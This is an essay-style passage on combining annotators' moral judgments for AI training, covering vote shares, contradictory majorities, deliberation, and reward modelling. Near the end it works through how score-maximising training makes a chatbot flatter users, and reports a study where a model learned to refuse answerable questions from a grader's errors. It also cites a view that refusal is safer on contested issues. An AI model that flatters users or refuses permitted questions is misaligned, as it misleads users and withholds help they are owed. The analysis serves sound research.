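Vote shares don't measure how much each person has at stake. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer a chatbot that jokes about suicide, while the other 40 have lost someone to suicide and find the jokes very painful. The majority label would mark the joking chatbot as better. If the developer stored the 60% instead of the label, they would know that people disagree, but not that one side has much more at stake.

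Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much this can matter. In their model, each person gives every option a value from 0 to 1 and prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(a − b))). Here a and b are the person's values for A and B, and β measures how consistently people choose what they value more. Suppose each of the 60 people values the jokes 0.1 more than no jokes, and each of the 40 values them 0.9 less. The jokes then make people worse off by 0.3 on average.

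If β is 5, only about 38% of comparisons favour the jokes, so the vote gives the better result. People with a slight preference often choose the option they like less, while those who find the jokes painful almost never do, so the noise makes the vote partly reflect how much people care. But if β is 20, even people with a slight preference choose fairly consistently, and the jokes win with 53% of comparisons.

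Gölz and colleagues prove that no training method can fully recover the lost information when each person makes only one comparison. In the worst case, the best possible average value is at least about β/2 times what any method achieves, so at β = 10 a method may deliver only a fifth of the best possible value. The usual method, which fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, can do much worse when training also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it normally does. Another method comes close to the theoretical limit by looking for a chatbot whose replies would not lose to any rival's in head-to-head votes.

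One remedy is to ask people how much they care. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) had five annotators say how much they would pay to replace one reply with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took only 6 to 10% longer than choosing a winner. Whitfill and Slocum point out that vote shares make fixing a spelling mistake look as important as removing dangerous medical advice, because nearly everyone would prefer the improved reply in both cases.

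Whitfill and Slocum aimed to help a developer decide which improvements matter most, not to weigh one person's interests against another's. Payments are a poor way to compare people's interests because rich people can offer more. They adjust for this by dividing each annotator's figures by how much those figures typically vary, but this would also shrink the figures of someone who really does have more to lose.

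The problem is less serious if annotators conscientiously answer the question "Is it wrong?" They should then consider the pain of the bereaved even if they enjoy the jokes themselves, and the 60 might well vote against their own preference. Comparisons of replies are more vulnerable to it because the developer asks people which reply they like.

### Training on the whole distribution

Developers could keep every annotator's vote, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically reduce the votes to a majority decision, and that some well-known systems were trained only on that decision. In three collections of human comparisons that the researchers examined, the majority averaged only 63%, 74% and 84% of the votes.

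Storing every annotator's vote may not be enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on all the votes instead of the majority's answer, and the models still favoured one reply about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply did better. It was 16 percentage points more likely than the ordinary models to rank a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one where people agreed.

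Halpern and colleagues train several reward models instead of one, so that the share of models ranking a reply higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer reply A, about 70% of the models should rank it higher. A single reward model that always ranks the majority's choice higher treats the 70% as 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. With three equally weighted models, two of which rank A higher, the squared error is about 0.001. In the researchers' experiments, two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single one could.

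The developer can then use the reward models to train several chatbots, but has to decide which one answers. A user could see a range of replies, choose a chatbot that suits them, or be given one at random, with probability proportional to its support. Random selection makes sense for story ideas but would be a strange way to give advice about a diary. On highly contested issues, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

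Matching the distribution also reproduces its faults. In Marta's town, about nine in ten reward models would favor answers hostile to Roma families. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much accuracy. But "extreme" means disagreeing with most people, so Luka, the one annotator who answers fairly, could count as extreme on these questions.

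Other researchers use the distribution of human judgments to test models. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, each with verdicts from about 30 commenters. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the model and the people found the behaviour acceptable. The best individual models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they gave the same verdict each time.

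The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's top ten. Both sets of figures are imperfect measures, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and Reddit commenters can read one another's replies.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when people and models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. This comparison is slightly unfair, since one person asked sixty times would also vary less than sixty people. The researchers reply that many users may consult the same model, so its lack of variety matters in practice.

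They also let people and models choose to flip a coin. People often did, but most models almost never did. Without this option, an even split between two patients could mean that all the annotators are certain of their answers, or that they are all torn and choosing almost at random. The developer would want to know which, because certainty on both sides is a sign of deep disagreement, while annotators who are torn may be facing a close call.

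Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models learned to choose the coin flip, but they had apparently learned only how often people hesitate, not what makes them hesitate. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and the models missed over three-quarters of the cases where people had flipped.

A probability attached to a label may measure confidence in the label rather than disagreement among people. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) analysed more than 250,000 judgments about which moral values a text expresses, using a version of Dawid and Skene's method for estimating annotators' reliability. The method assumes that each text has one true label, so a result of 80% means that the label is probably correct, not that 80% of people hold that view. More votes from reliable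 annotators would normally push the result towards 0 or 100%. This is reasonable if a correct answer exists, but if people have different values, the method will treat some of their differences as error.

### Keeping only the questions people agree on

Some developers avoid the problem by removing questions that divide annotators. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ETHICS, and one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied was first released without the most divisive comparisons.

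Such a filter can remove many errors. In the earlier example of 800 plain and 200 misleading questions, the majority of a five-person panel is wrong about 21% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous answers, about 11% of the remaining labels are wrong, but only about 300 questions are left.

The filter has the opposite effect when everyone shares a prejudice. Suppose the developer recruits nine of Marta's neighbours and not Luka. On the 80 questions about everyday cruelty, each neighbour makes four mistakes, and no two err on the same question, so 36 questions have one dissenter and 44 have none. On the 20 questions about Roma families, all nine give the hostile answer, so 20 of the 100 majority labels are wrong. Keeping only unanimous answers removes 36 correct labels and none of the wrong ones. That leaves 20 wrong labels out of 64, which raises the error rate from 20% to 31%.

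A test that includes only cases people agree on can also make a model look better than it is. Dickerson and colleagues found that models nearly always matched people when every consideration favored the same patient, but often disagreed with the majority when the considerations conflicted. Such a test would miss these disagreements, even though people are most likely to want advice on contested cases.

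*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the moral reasoning of people and models, also excludes questions without a majority from its agreement scores. But it uses the majority label only as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth", and records which principles people chose to justify their answers.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

People's reasons matter because a majority can accept the reasons for a conclusion and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a travel website tells customers "Only three rooms left!" when it has only three but the hotel has dozens. The developer asks annotators whether the message is deceptive, whether deceiving customers here would be wrong, and whether the message is a wrongful deception. The annotators split into three equal groups.

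| | Is the message deceptive? | Would deception here be wrong? | Is it a wrongful deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third think the message misleads people but costs them nothing | Yes | No | No |
| A third think it misleads people and is wrong to do so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A third think deception would be wrong, but the message is literally true | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

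Every annotator is consistent, but the majority labels contradict each other. Most annotators judge that the message is deceptive, and most judge that deception here is wrong, yet most also judge that the message is not a wrongful deception. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed a similar problem in courts, where most judges may agree that a contract was valid and most may agree that the defendant broke it, while most also find the defendant not liable.

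A model trained on the labels would learn to give contradictory answers. Adding more annotators won't fix this if they divide in the same way, and the developer may not notice the contradiction because the three questions may be far apart in a large dataset.

The developer could avoid the contradiction by asking only about the conclusion, or only about the premises and working out the conclusion from the majority answers. In this example, the two procedures give opposite results. Voting on the premises can be more accurate. Suppose both premises are true and each annotator judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently. Only 49% will accept both (0.7 × 0.7), so a large group will almost certainly reject the conclusion, even though it accepts each premise by a wide margin. If either premise is false, both procedures give the correct answer in a large group. But the advantage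 depends on having chosen the right premises, and voting on them can produce a conclusion that most people reject.

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried something like this in *Are You the A-hole?*, using 600 divisive posts from the Reddit board where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model read each comment and recorded whether the commenter thought there was harm, intent, empathy or an apology. It also rated how fair and well argued the comment was. A program then decided each of the four points by what amounts to a majority vote, with comments weighted by their ratings. Fixed rules turned the results into a verdict. For example, anyone who had intentionally caused unjustified harm was in the wrong, whether or not they apologised.

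The verdicts differed from the board's official ones in 62% of cases and were usually stricter. Human evaluators agreed with the new verdicts 86% of the time. The official verdict comes from the single most popular comment rather than a count, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how often majorities contradict themselves. The method also gave well-argued comments more weight, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from voting on premises. The researchers, rather than the commenters, decided that an apology can't excuse intentional harm.

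### When to defer to a majority

Pettit (2007), in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony*, uses the discursive dilemma to argue that we shouldn't generally defer to majorities on moral questions. In his opening example, you witness a car accident and think you saw the car go through a red light. If most of the other witnesses, who were as impartial and well placed as you, say otherwise, it is reasonable to change your mind.

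Beliefs about whether abortion is wrong are tied to many others, such as what makes killing wrong and what a pregnant woman may decide for herself. If you adopted the majority view on each of these questions, you could end up with beliefs that can't all be true. You would then have to reject at least one majority view, and the votes alone might not tell you which. You would have to use your own judgment, which deference was supposed to replace. Deferring about the colour of the traffic light seldom causes this trouble, because few other beliefs depend on it.

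Pettit suggests deferring only to larger majorities, such as 70%. In the hotel example, suppose at least 70% of annotators accepted each of the three majority answers. At most 30% would then reject any one of them, so at most 90% would reject at least one. At least 10% would accept all three and contradict themselves. So if every annotator is consistent, the three answers can't all have 70% support. Any threshold above two-thirds has the same effect.

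But *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) shows that 70% is too low for longer arguments. If the conclusion depends on three premises, 75% of people can accept each premise while 75% reject the conclusion. In general, if k statements can't all be true but any k − 1 of them can, only a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees that they won't all pass. A moral rule with nine conditions would need a threshold above 90%, since the nine conditions and the denial of the conclusion make ten statements. As the questions become more connected, the required threshold approaches unanimity.

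High thresholds also leave some questions unanswered. If 80% of annotators call the message deceptive and 80% think deception here would be wrong, as few as 60% may accept both. A developer using a 70% threshold would then store both premises but no answer on the conclusion that follows from them. Still, a threshold just above two-thirds rules out every contradiction among three or fewer statements. List considers this a real benefit, since contradictions are more glaring when they involve fewer statements and no human is perfectly consistent.

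Storing the vote shares avoids the contradiction. In the hotel example, 67% accept each premise and 33% accept the conclusion. These figures are consistent, just as rain can be likely on Saturday and likely on Sunday but unlikely on both days. They become contradictory only when the developer rounds each one to yes or no. List acknowledges that one could treat votes as evidence and revise degrees of belief instead of adopting beliefs outright, but this requires assumptions about the voters' reliability and independence that his results about thresholds don't need.

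For the same reason, passing an agreement threshold is little evidence that a judgment is true. Marta's neighbours would easily reach 70% agreement on every question about Roma families, and their answers might be perfectly consistent.

### Deciding whom to count and how

The result for the hotel's message depends on how the developer combines the votes. Voting on the conclusion clears the website, voting on the premises finds it at fault, and requiring 70% agreement gives no answer. Recruiting more people from one of the three groups could change the result again. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) consider such choices moral decisions in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

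Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers can't avoid difficult moral questions by letting the public answer them, because somebody still has to decide who gets a say, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. They conclude that voting moves the moral decision into these choices, where it is less visible and people may mistake it for a technical detail. They don't reject voting, but they want developers to state these choices openly, defend them and remain willing to change them.

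Sometimes it may be better not to combine views at all. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want their own phone to block nude pictures, and Baum and Slavkovik think that overruling this person by a vote of all users would violate their autonomy. A public system is different because its decisions affect many people, but even there one person, such as the doctor responsible for a patient, may deserve the final say.

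Defenders of voting methods can reply that developers have no neutral alternative. Gölz and colleagues show that the usual way of training on comparisons already amounts to a voting rule when nothing ties the chatbot to its original behaviour. The rule is a version of the Borda count, which picks the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons. A developer who ignores voting theory therefore still uses a voting rule, but without comparing it with others. Voting theory makes such comparisons possible by showing, for example, that one training method provides guarantees about average value that another doesn't.

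Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that this theory should guide how developers handle conflicting feedback. According to Baum and Slavkovik, they recommend looking for rules with certain properties. For instance, adding a near-copy of one option shouldn't change the result, and nobody should be able to gain by misreporting their view. Baum and Slavkovik find these two properties fairly uncontroversial. They have more doubts about anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who cast which vote, because a person's experience may be a good reason to give their view more weight. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can have every property that seems desirable.

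The defenders have a good point that choosing a voting rule can be easier than answering the question put to the vote, since people who will never agree about eating meat may still agree that a vote shouldn't reward lying. But a rule that everyone accepts as fair need not be accurate, and properties such as not rewarding lying concern how to treat the votes once we know who the voters are. Marta's town could correctly apply a rule with all the properties Conitzer and colleagues recommend without having asked any Roma families.

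## Discussion and reflection before the vote

Before aggregating annotators' verdicts, a developer can try to improve them by letting annotators talk, giving them information or asking them to think again. *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that Condorcet's theorem leaves out the time between announcing a vote and holding it, when people can become better judges through their own work or by talking to each other.

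Discussion before the vote can also make annotators' judgments more alike. When one annotator tells the others something they didn't know, each may become more likely to be right. But if the information is misleading, they will all be wrong together.

### What talk gains and what it costs

Let p be the annotators' competence and m their effective number of votes. The share of correct votes is p on average, with a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/m). The majority is right when that share is above one half, so its reliability depends on how many typical errors lie between p and one half. The square of that number is

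m × (p − ½)²/(p(1 − p)).

Suppose each rater is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and count correlated votes as the smaller number of independent votes that would be equally reliable, called effective votes. Discussion then makes the majority more reliable, at least roughly, when it raises the number of effective votes multiplied by (p − 0.5)²/(p(1 − p)). This multiplier is 0.042 when p is 0.6 and 0.190 when p is 0.7, so raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 makes up for losing as much as 78% of the effective votes. Raising it to 0.65 makes up for losing 58%.

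Suppose 100 independent annotators each have a competence of 0.6, so their majority is right about 98% of the time. One big discussion raises their competence to 0.7 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.1. They are now equivalent to only about nine independent votes, and their majority is right about 91% of the time. If they instead talk in 20 separate groups of five, with the same gain in competence and a correlation of 0.5 inside each group but none between groups, they are equivalent to about 33 independent votes, and their majority is right more than 99% of the time. A developer who wants annotators to talk should therefore keep the groups small and separate.

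These averages don't show what happens on questions that most people get wrong. Suppose an act is wrong because of a fact that only one annotator in four knows, and the others call the act acceptable. A large vote without discussion goes 75 to 25 for the wrong answer. In groups of five, 76% of the groups include at least one person who knows the fact, so 76% get the question right if that person always convinces the others.

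The same arithmetic applies to a false rumour. If one annotator in four believes that a Roma family robbed the last campsite it stayed at, and always convinces the rest of their group, 76% of groups will vote against the family, even though 75% of annotators would have sided with it in a silent vote. Discussion spreads whatever people find convincing, so it helps only if true and relevant points tend to convince people more than false ones.

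*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) gives a more detailed model. Each person has some evidence, which can be facts, arguments or intuitions, and votes for the side it favours. Voting without discussion can then misuse evidence in three ways. It counts a widely known point once for every voter who knows it. It gives a well-informed voter no more weight than an ignorant one. It also misses conclusions that need two points together, as when one annotator knows how tightly farmers confine pigs, another knows how intelligent pigs are, and neither fact seems decisive alone.

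In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, discussion reliably reduces the second and third kinds of waste but can make the first kind worse. This happens when people start with entirely separate evidence, when they share little but readily absorb what they hear, or when some points are much easier to express or understand than others. One vivid story can then decide everybody's vote. They recommend discussions in which people share a lot and no type of evidence has an advantage, though some people may reasonably speak more than others.

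*You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) gives a small example of how quickly discussion can lead a group to the worse option. There are five reasons for option A and four equally weighty reasons for option B, so A is better. Two people each know two reasons for A and one for B, and a third knows one for A and two for B. They vote two to one for A. Hoping to correct the others, the third person tells them both of his reasons for B. Each of them now knows three reasons for B and two for A, so the group agrees on B and stops talking. If the nine reasons they knew were all different, sharing all of them would have kept the group on A.

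Bauer and Haret prove that very large groups can recover from this. After the first dissenters have won most people over, those who still support A become the dissenters and share their own reasons, until nearly all the evidence is public. But this works only if enough supporters of A remain, and a group of five may have none. A moderator can reduce the danger by asking everyone for reasons on both sides, even when the group already agrees.

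### Two minutes with strangers

*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with audiences at public talks, 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The Buenos Aires audience judged four acts, including an abortion at 20 weeks and parents smothering their crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill the whole family. The Vancouver audience judged two, including deleting an AI program that had asked not to be deleted. Each person privately rated how acceptable an act was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then had two minutes to discuss it in groups of three and agree on a rating if they could. In Buenos Aires, each person then privately rated the act again.

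Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and those at the extremes were not. The middle person also had the most influence on the joint rating. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays" and think they mediated between the others. But the researchers didn't assign anyone's confidence, so something else about these people may have mattered.

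After talking, 45.5% of those who started at the extremes of their group changed their ratings, compared with 12.8% in a separate set of 98 students who answered an unrelated quiz instead. The crowd's average rating of each act changed by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, because about as many groups became more extreme (41%) as became more moderate (43%).

These changes are hard to see as improvements. If smothering the baby was wrong, and two people who start at 0 and 10 meet at 5, one has moved towards the truth and the other away from it. The middle person wasn't always a moderate either, since in a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10, that person is at 9. People also became more confident after talking, even when their group had failed to agree, so a developer shouldn't take greater confidence as a sign that the discussion went well.

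### Joint verdicts that people don't keep

A joint verdict may also differ from what the group's members think. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, studied stories in which somebody breaks a moral rule for the greater good, for example by killing one person to save several or lying to raise money for people in need. In the first of two experiments, 73 people in Munich privately rated 16 such decisions from 1 (not acceptable) to 7 (fully acceptable). They then discussed eight of the decisions in groups of four or five, for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a joint rating for each. Afterwards they privately rated all 16 again.

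The joint ratings were more favourable to breaking the rule than the private ratings made before or after. The two sets of private ratings did not differ, whether or not the group had discussed the story. People had apparently agreed to verdicts they did not hold afterwards.

The second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, gave a less clear result. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports an average rating of 3.87 before discussion, 4.11 when groups rated jointly, and 4.01 in private afterwards. The joint ratings were significantly higher than the first ones, but the later private ratings did not differ significantly from either, so some of the change may have lasted. The shift is small, but it crosses 4, the neutral point on the scale, so a developer who turned these averages into labels would record "unacceptable" before the discussion and "acceptable" during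 it.

Keshmirian and her co-authors suggest that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. Participants reported less stress after the group stage than before it, which fits this explanation. However, they reported even less in the final private round, when their ratings were no more favourable to rule-breaking than the joint ones, which fits it poorly. A follow-up study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, found that groups paid more attention to consequences than individuals did, but cared just as much about moral rules and were no more willing to act. Perhaps groups focus more on consequences because they are easier to talk about. It is easy to say "It saves five people", but many people find it hard to explain why they still feel that the act is wrong. That would be an example of Dietrich and Spiekermann's worry about evidence that is easy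 to share.

Whether the groups judged better depends on whether the greater good justified breaking the rules, the question participants were asked to decide. Utilitarians would welcome the shift, but many other philosophers would not. If a developer wants to know what people would accept on reflection, the later private verdicts are better evidence than the group verdicts because nobody had to compromise to give them.

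### Seeing how the crowd voted

People can also influence each other without exchanging reasons. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people two everyday dilemmas each, drawn from 135 on Reddit. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed with them, how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, or both, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again.

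In the control group, 5.3% of answers weakened, which means people changed their verdict or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% for those who saw how the commenters had divided, 10.6% for those who saw how certain the commenters were, and 12.1% for those who saw both. Among people who saw only the division, 27.3% of answers weakened when most commenters disagreed with the participant, and 7.9% when most agreed. Many people also became more confident. These effects may be smaller on ordinary questions, since Chen and colleagues chose many dilemmas that had split the commenters almost evenly.

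Nobody had learned anything new about the dilemmas, and Chen and colleagues say the revised judgments need not be better. People can still reasonably become less sure when most others disagree, since a majority opinion is sometimes evidence. But the revised votes can mislead a developer who counts them. If 100 annotators see that most Reddit commenters blame the husband, and ten annotators switch sides for that reason, those ten votes repeat the commenters' opinion and add no independent judgments.

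When people saw both kinds of information, those whose own side sounded certain were less likely to waver. That could help Luka stand by his fair answers about Roma families if he knew that a few others firmly agreed with him, but it could equally help his neighbours ignore a good objection.

A majority's influence can also be one-sided. In one earlier experiment that Keshmirian describes, people moved towards a majority that upheld a moral rule, but not towards one that favoured breaking it for the greater good. Hiding the vote count until everyone has given a final answer avoids these problems and costs nothing.

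### What factual questions can teach

Researchers can test whether discussion improves judgment when they know the right answers. Equality by Lot's *How can we improve democracy?* (2017) quotes an account of an experiment in Buenos Aires in which almost 10,000 people answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, first alone and then in groups of five. Discussion made the crowd's answers much more accurate.

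Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of group discussion in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose which of two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development was true. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two AI models, each defending one claim. It stayed at about 50% when a single AI model argued for one claim and answered questions.

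Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Group majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% of the time after it, or 65.3% if more confident people's votes got more weight.

Parts of this carry over to moral questions. Many moral disagreements depend on facts, such as whether lobsters feel pain, and there is no reason why people should learn these facts differently from any others. Hearing both sides should help with them, though hearing only one side may not. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall can often convince others by explaining how they know. But if two people agree on every fact about lobsters and disagree about how much the pain matters, neither has a comparable way to convince the other.

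Giving confident people more weight is also riskier on moral questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, participants who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. No one has a similar figure for moral verdicts, and Marta's neighbours may be very confident in their judgments about Roma families.

### When language models discuss

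A developer might hope to save money by having AI models discuss moral dilemmas instead of people. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five language models 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models voted separately, then discussed any dilemma they disagreed on for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas before discussion and 947 after it.

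The researchers compared how much each feature of the victims, such as species or gender, swayed the models' choices with how much it had swayed people's. The average gap grew from 0.209 before discussion to 0.315 afterward. The models had settled on simple rules such as always saving humans, whereas people's preferences were less absolute. The gap for species rose from 0.03 to 0.37, although the gap for gender almost disappeared.

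Some of this change may have nothing to do with discussion. The first figure comes from 5,000 separate votes and the second from 1,000 group decisions, and combining votes makes preferences look stronger by itself. If five independent voters each spare the humans 80% of the time, their majority will do so 94% of the time without any discussion. The benchmark also only records what people chose, so moving away from it isn't necessarily a mistake. Always saving a child rather than a cat may well be right. The experiment is better evidence that a panel of models is a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

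In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas and reported that they were more utilitarian in groups of two or three than alone. On Carro and colleagues' factual questions, which have checkable answers, discussion lowered the accuracy of three copies of one model from 49% to 44% when they had to agree. In similar panels that did not have to agree, a copy gave up its answer 26% of the time when it alone was right, but only 18% of the time when it alone was wrong. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58% to 64%. The researchers had told the models which beliefs to start with, and newer models may behave differently, but requiring copies of one model to agree looks like a bad idea.

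### Thinking again alone

Annotators can also reconsider without hearing from anyone else. Asking the same question twice in one sitting changes little, as the 5.3% in Chen and colleagues' control group suggests. Waiting a week changes more, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that most of the change is noise. A second answer is therefore useful mainly for showing how settled a verdict is.

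A little extra time doesn't seem to help much. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, order and wording still affected people's judgments after a 15-second pause. But 15 seconds is a weak test of reflection, and somebody who thinks about a friend's abortion for a month may learn something that no online experiment would detect.

Asking for reasons can change verdicts in a predictable direction. Keshmirian cites experiments in which more reasoning made individuals more willing to break a rule for the greater good. As with her groups, calling this progress means taking a side in ethics. Reasons are more clearly useful to the developer, who can check them. If an annotator writes that boiling a lobster is fine because lobsters have no nerves, the developer knows that the verdict depends on a mistake. But people may not know why they reached a verdict, so a good stated reason doesn't guarantee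 a good verdict.

Giving people information has the best support of the four methods, though the evidence comes from factual questions. It also lets whoever writes the information influence the vote. Two authors who disagree about the moral question are less likely to leave out an inconvenient fact than one author or two who agree.

### A procedure for considered verdicts

A paid annotator could come much closer than most do now to meeting Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, such as knowing the facts, hearing every side and having nothing to gain. For a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, a developer could proceed as follows:

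1. Two people who disagree about the answer write a one-page briefing. It contains the facts they both accept, the best reasons on each side and, where possible, a first-hand account from someone the practice affects. For the pigs, a farmer and a vet might have to do.
2. Twenty-five annotators from different backgrounds state any personal interest in the matter, then give a private verdict and a reason.
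3. They read the briefing and discuss the question in five separate groups of five. Everyone gives their reasons before anyone replies. No group has to agree, and nobody sees a vote count.
4. The next day, each annotator gives a final private verdict and says how confident they are. "I can't decide" is a permitted answer, and half of them see a different wording.
5. The developer stores both verdicts, the reasons and the group each person was in.

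Step 3 could also be done in writing. In the Delphi method (unrelated to the AI system of that name), people give anonymous answers and reasons over several rounds and can revise them each time. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a review in which such groups did better than simply pooling separate answers in 12 of 14 studies. Anonymity would make it easier for someone like Luka to disagree, but it would also hide who had first-hand experience.

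The procedure can't supply an objection that nobody raises. Twenty-five of Marta's neighbours could complete every step and become more confident in their hostility. The first-hand account therefore matters, and the developer should also recruit some Roma annotators and put at least two in the same group so that nobody has to argue alone. Even then, the neighbours might not listen. If the first and final verdicts differ, the developer should read the annotators' reasons to see whether they learned something or gave in.

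The main drawback is cost. Suppose each annotator spends three minutes on the first verdict, five on the briefing, ten on the discussion and two on the final verdict. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid their participants, about £8.36 an hour, 25 annotators would cost about £70 per question, before paying anyone to write the briefing or moderate the groups. Five annotators who spend 30 seconds each would cost about 35 pence. Using the longer process for all 1.7 million entries in Delphi's Norm Bank would cost nearly £120 million.

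A developer could instead use the procedure on the most contested and consequential questions, and on a random sample of the rest. A sample of 200 would cost about £14,000. If the majority after discussion and reflection matched the quick majority on all 200, the two would probably differ on fewer than 1.5% of the remaining questions. If they differed mainly on, say, questions about animals, the developer would know to replace those quick labels first.

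## What a model learns from a majority's mistakes

Suppose a developer's checks suggest that only about 1.5% of its moral labels are wrong. Someone looking up a verdict could reasonably trust these labels, but a model trained on them may give wrong answers far more often, depending on whether the mistakes follow a pattern and how strongly training favours high scores.

### Predicting labels and maximising scores

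A model that predicts labels can become more accurate than the labels. Suppose a developer stores one annotator's verdict on each of 10,000 questions about everyday cruelty, and 10% of the verdicts are random slips. Nothing in the questions indicates which verdicts are slips, so a well-trained model gives the correct answer a probability of about 90% on each question. Its most probable answer is therefore nearly always correct.

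If annotators from the same town all give hostile answers about Roma families, a model trained on their judgments learns that prejudice as readily as it learns that mocking someone's stammer is wrong.

Training a chatbot to earn high scores can do more damage. Suppose 5% of its replies to moral questions flatter the user instead of giving sound advice, and annotators like flattery so much that the reward model scores every flattering reply above every sound one. If the chatbot drafts 16 replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the user gets sound advice only if all 16 drafts are sound, which has a probability of 0.95^16, or 44%. The user therefore gets a flattering reply 56% of the time. With 100 drafts, the figure is over 99%.

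This reward model would do well in an ordinary test, ranking more than 90% of pairs correctly. If flattery is the only thing it scores wrongly, it ranks the worse of two random replies higher only when exactly one of them is flattering, which happens 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The trouble comes from selecting so strongly for a high score. If the software discarded the lower-scoring half of a large batch of drafts and picked at random from the rest, only 10% of replies would be flattering.

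Reinforcement learning favours high scores more gradually. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the original model. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(g/β), where g is how much higher the flattering reply scores than a sound one. Suppose all flattering replies get one score and all sound replies another, and 95% of annotators prefer the flattering reply. In a standard reward model, g is then ln 19, so training at β = 1 multiplies the odds by 19. If 5% of the original model's replies were flattering, half are flattering after training. At β = 0.5, 95% are.

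Even a mild preference can have this effect if the penalty is weak. If only 60% of annotators prefer flattery, the gap is ln 1.5, and at β = 0.1 the share of flattering replies rises from 5% to 75%.

### Which mistakes spread to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a grader's errors a model carries over to questions it never trained on. In 814 training runs, they taught two small language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, a rejected answer nothing, and "I don't know" half a point. In many runs, the grader was an AI judge without an answer key.

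One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, could correctly name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. None of these 187 questions appeared in training, but the 750 training questions included twelve others of the same kind that the model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions, while it still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so training had not erased the answers.

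To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts, 1.6% of the training set, by hand. They used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The model refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

The model also refused more former-state capitals than its judges did. Across four judges, it refused 62 to 95% of those that its own judge would have accepted. Each judge was merely more likely to reject capitals of former states than those of present-day ones, but the model learned something close to a rule. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared this tendency. The two models trained on the majority vote refused 85% and 95% of the capitals. Overall accuracy and the total number of refusals did not reveal the problem, since both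 were similar in models trained with equally many random rejections.

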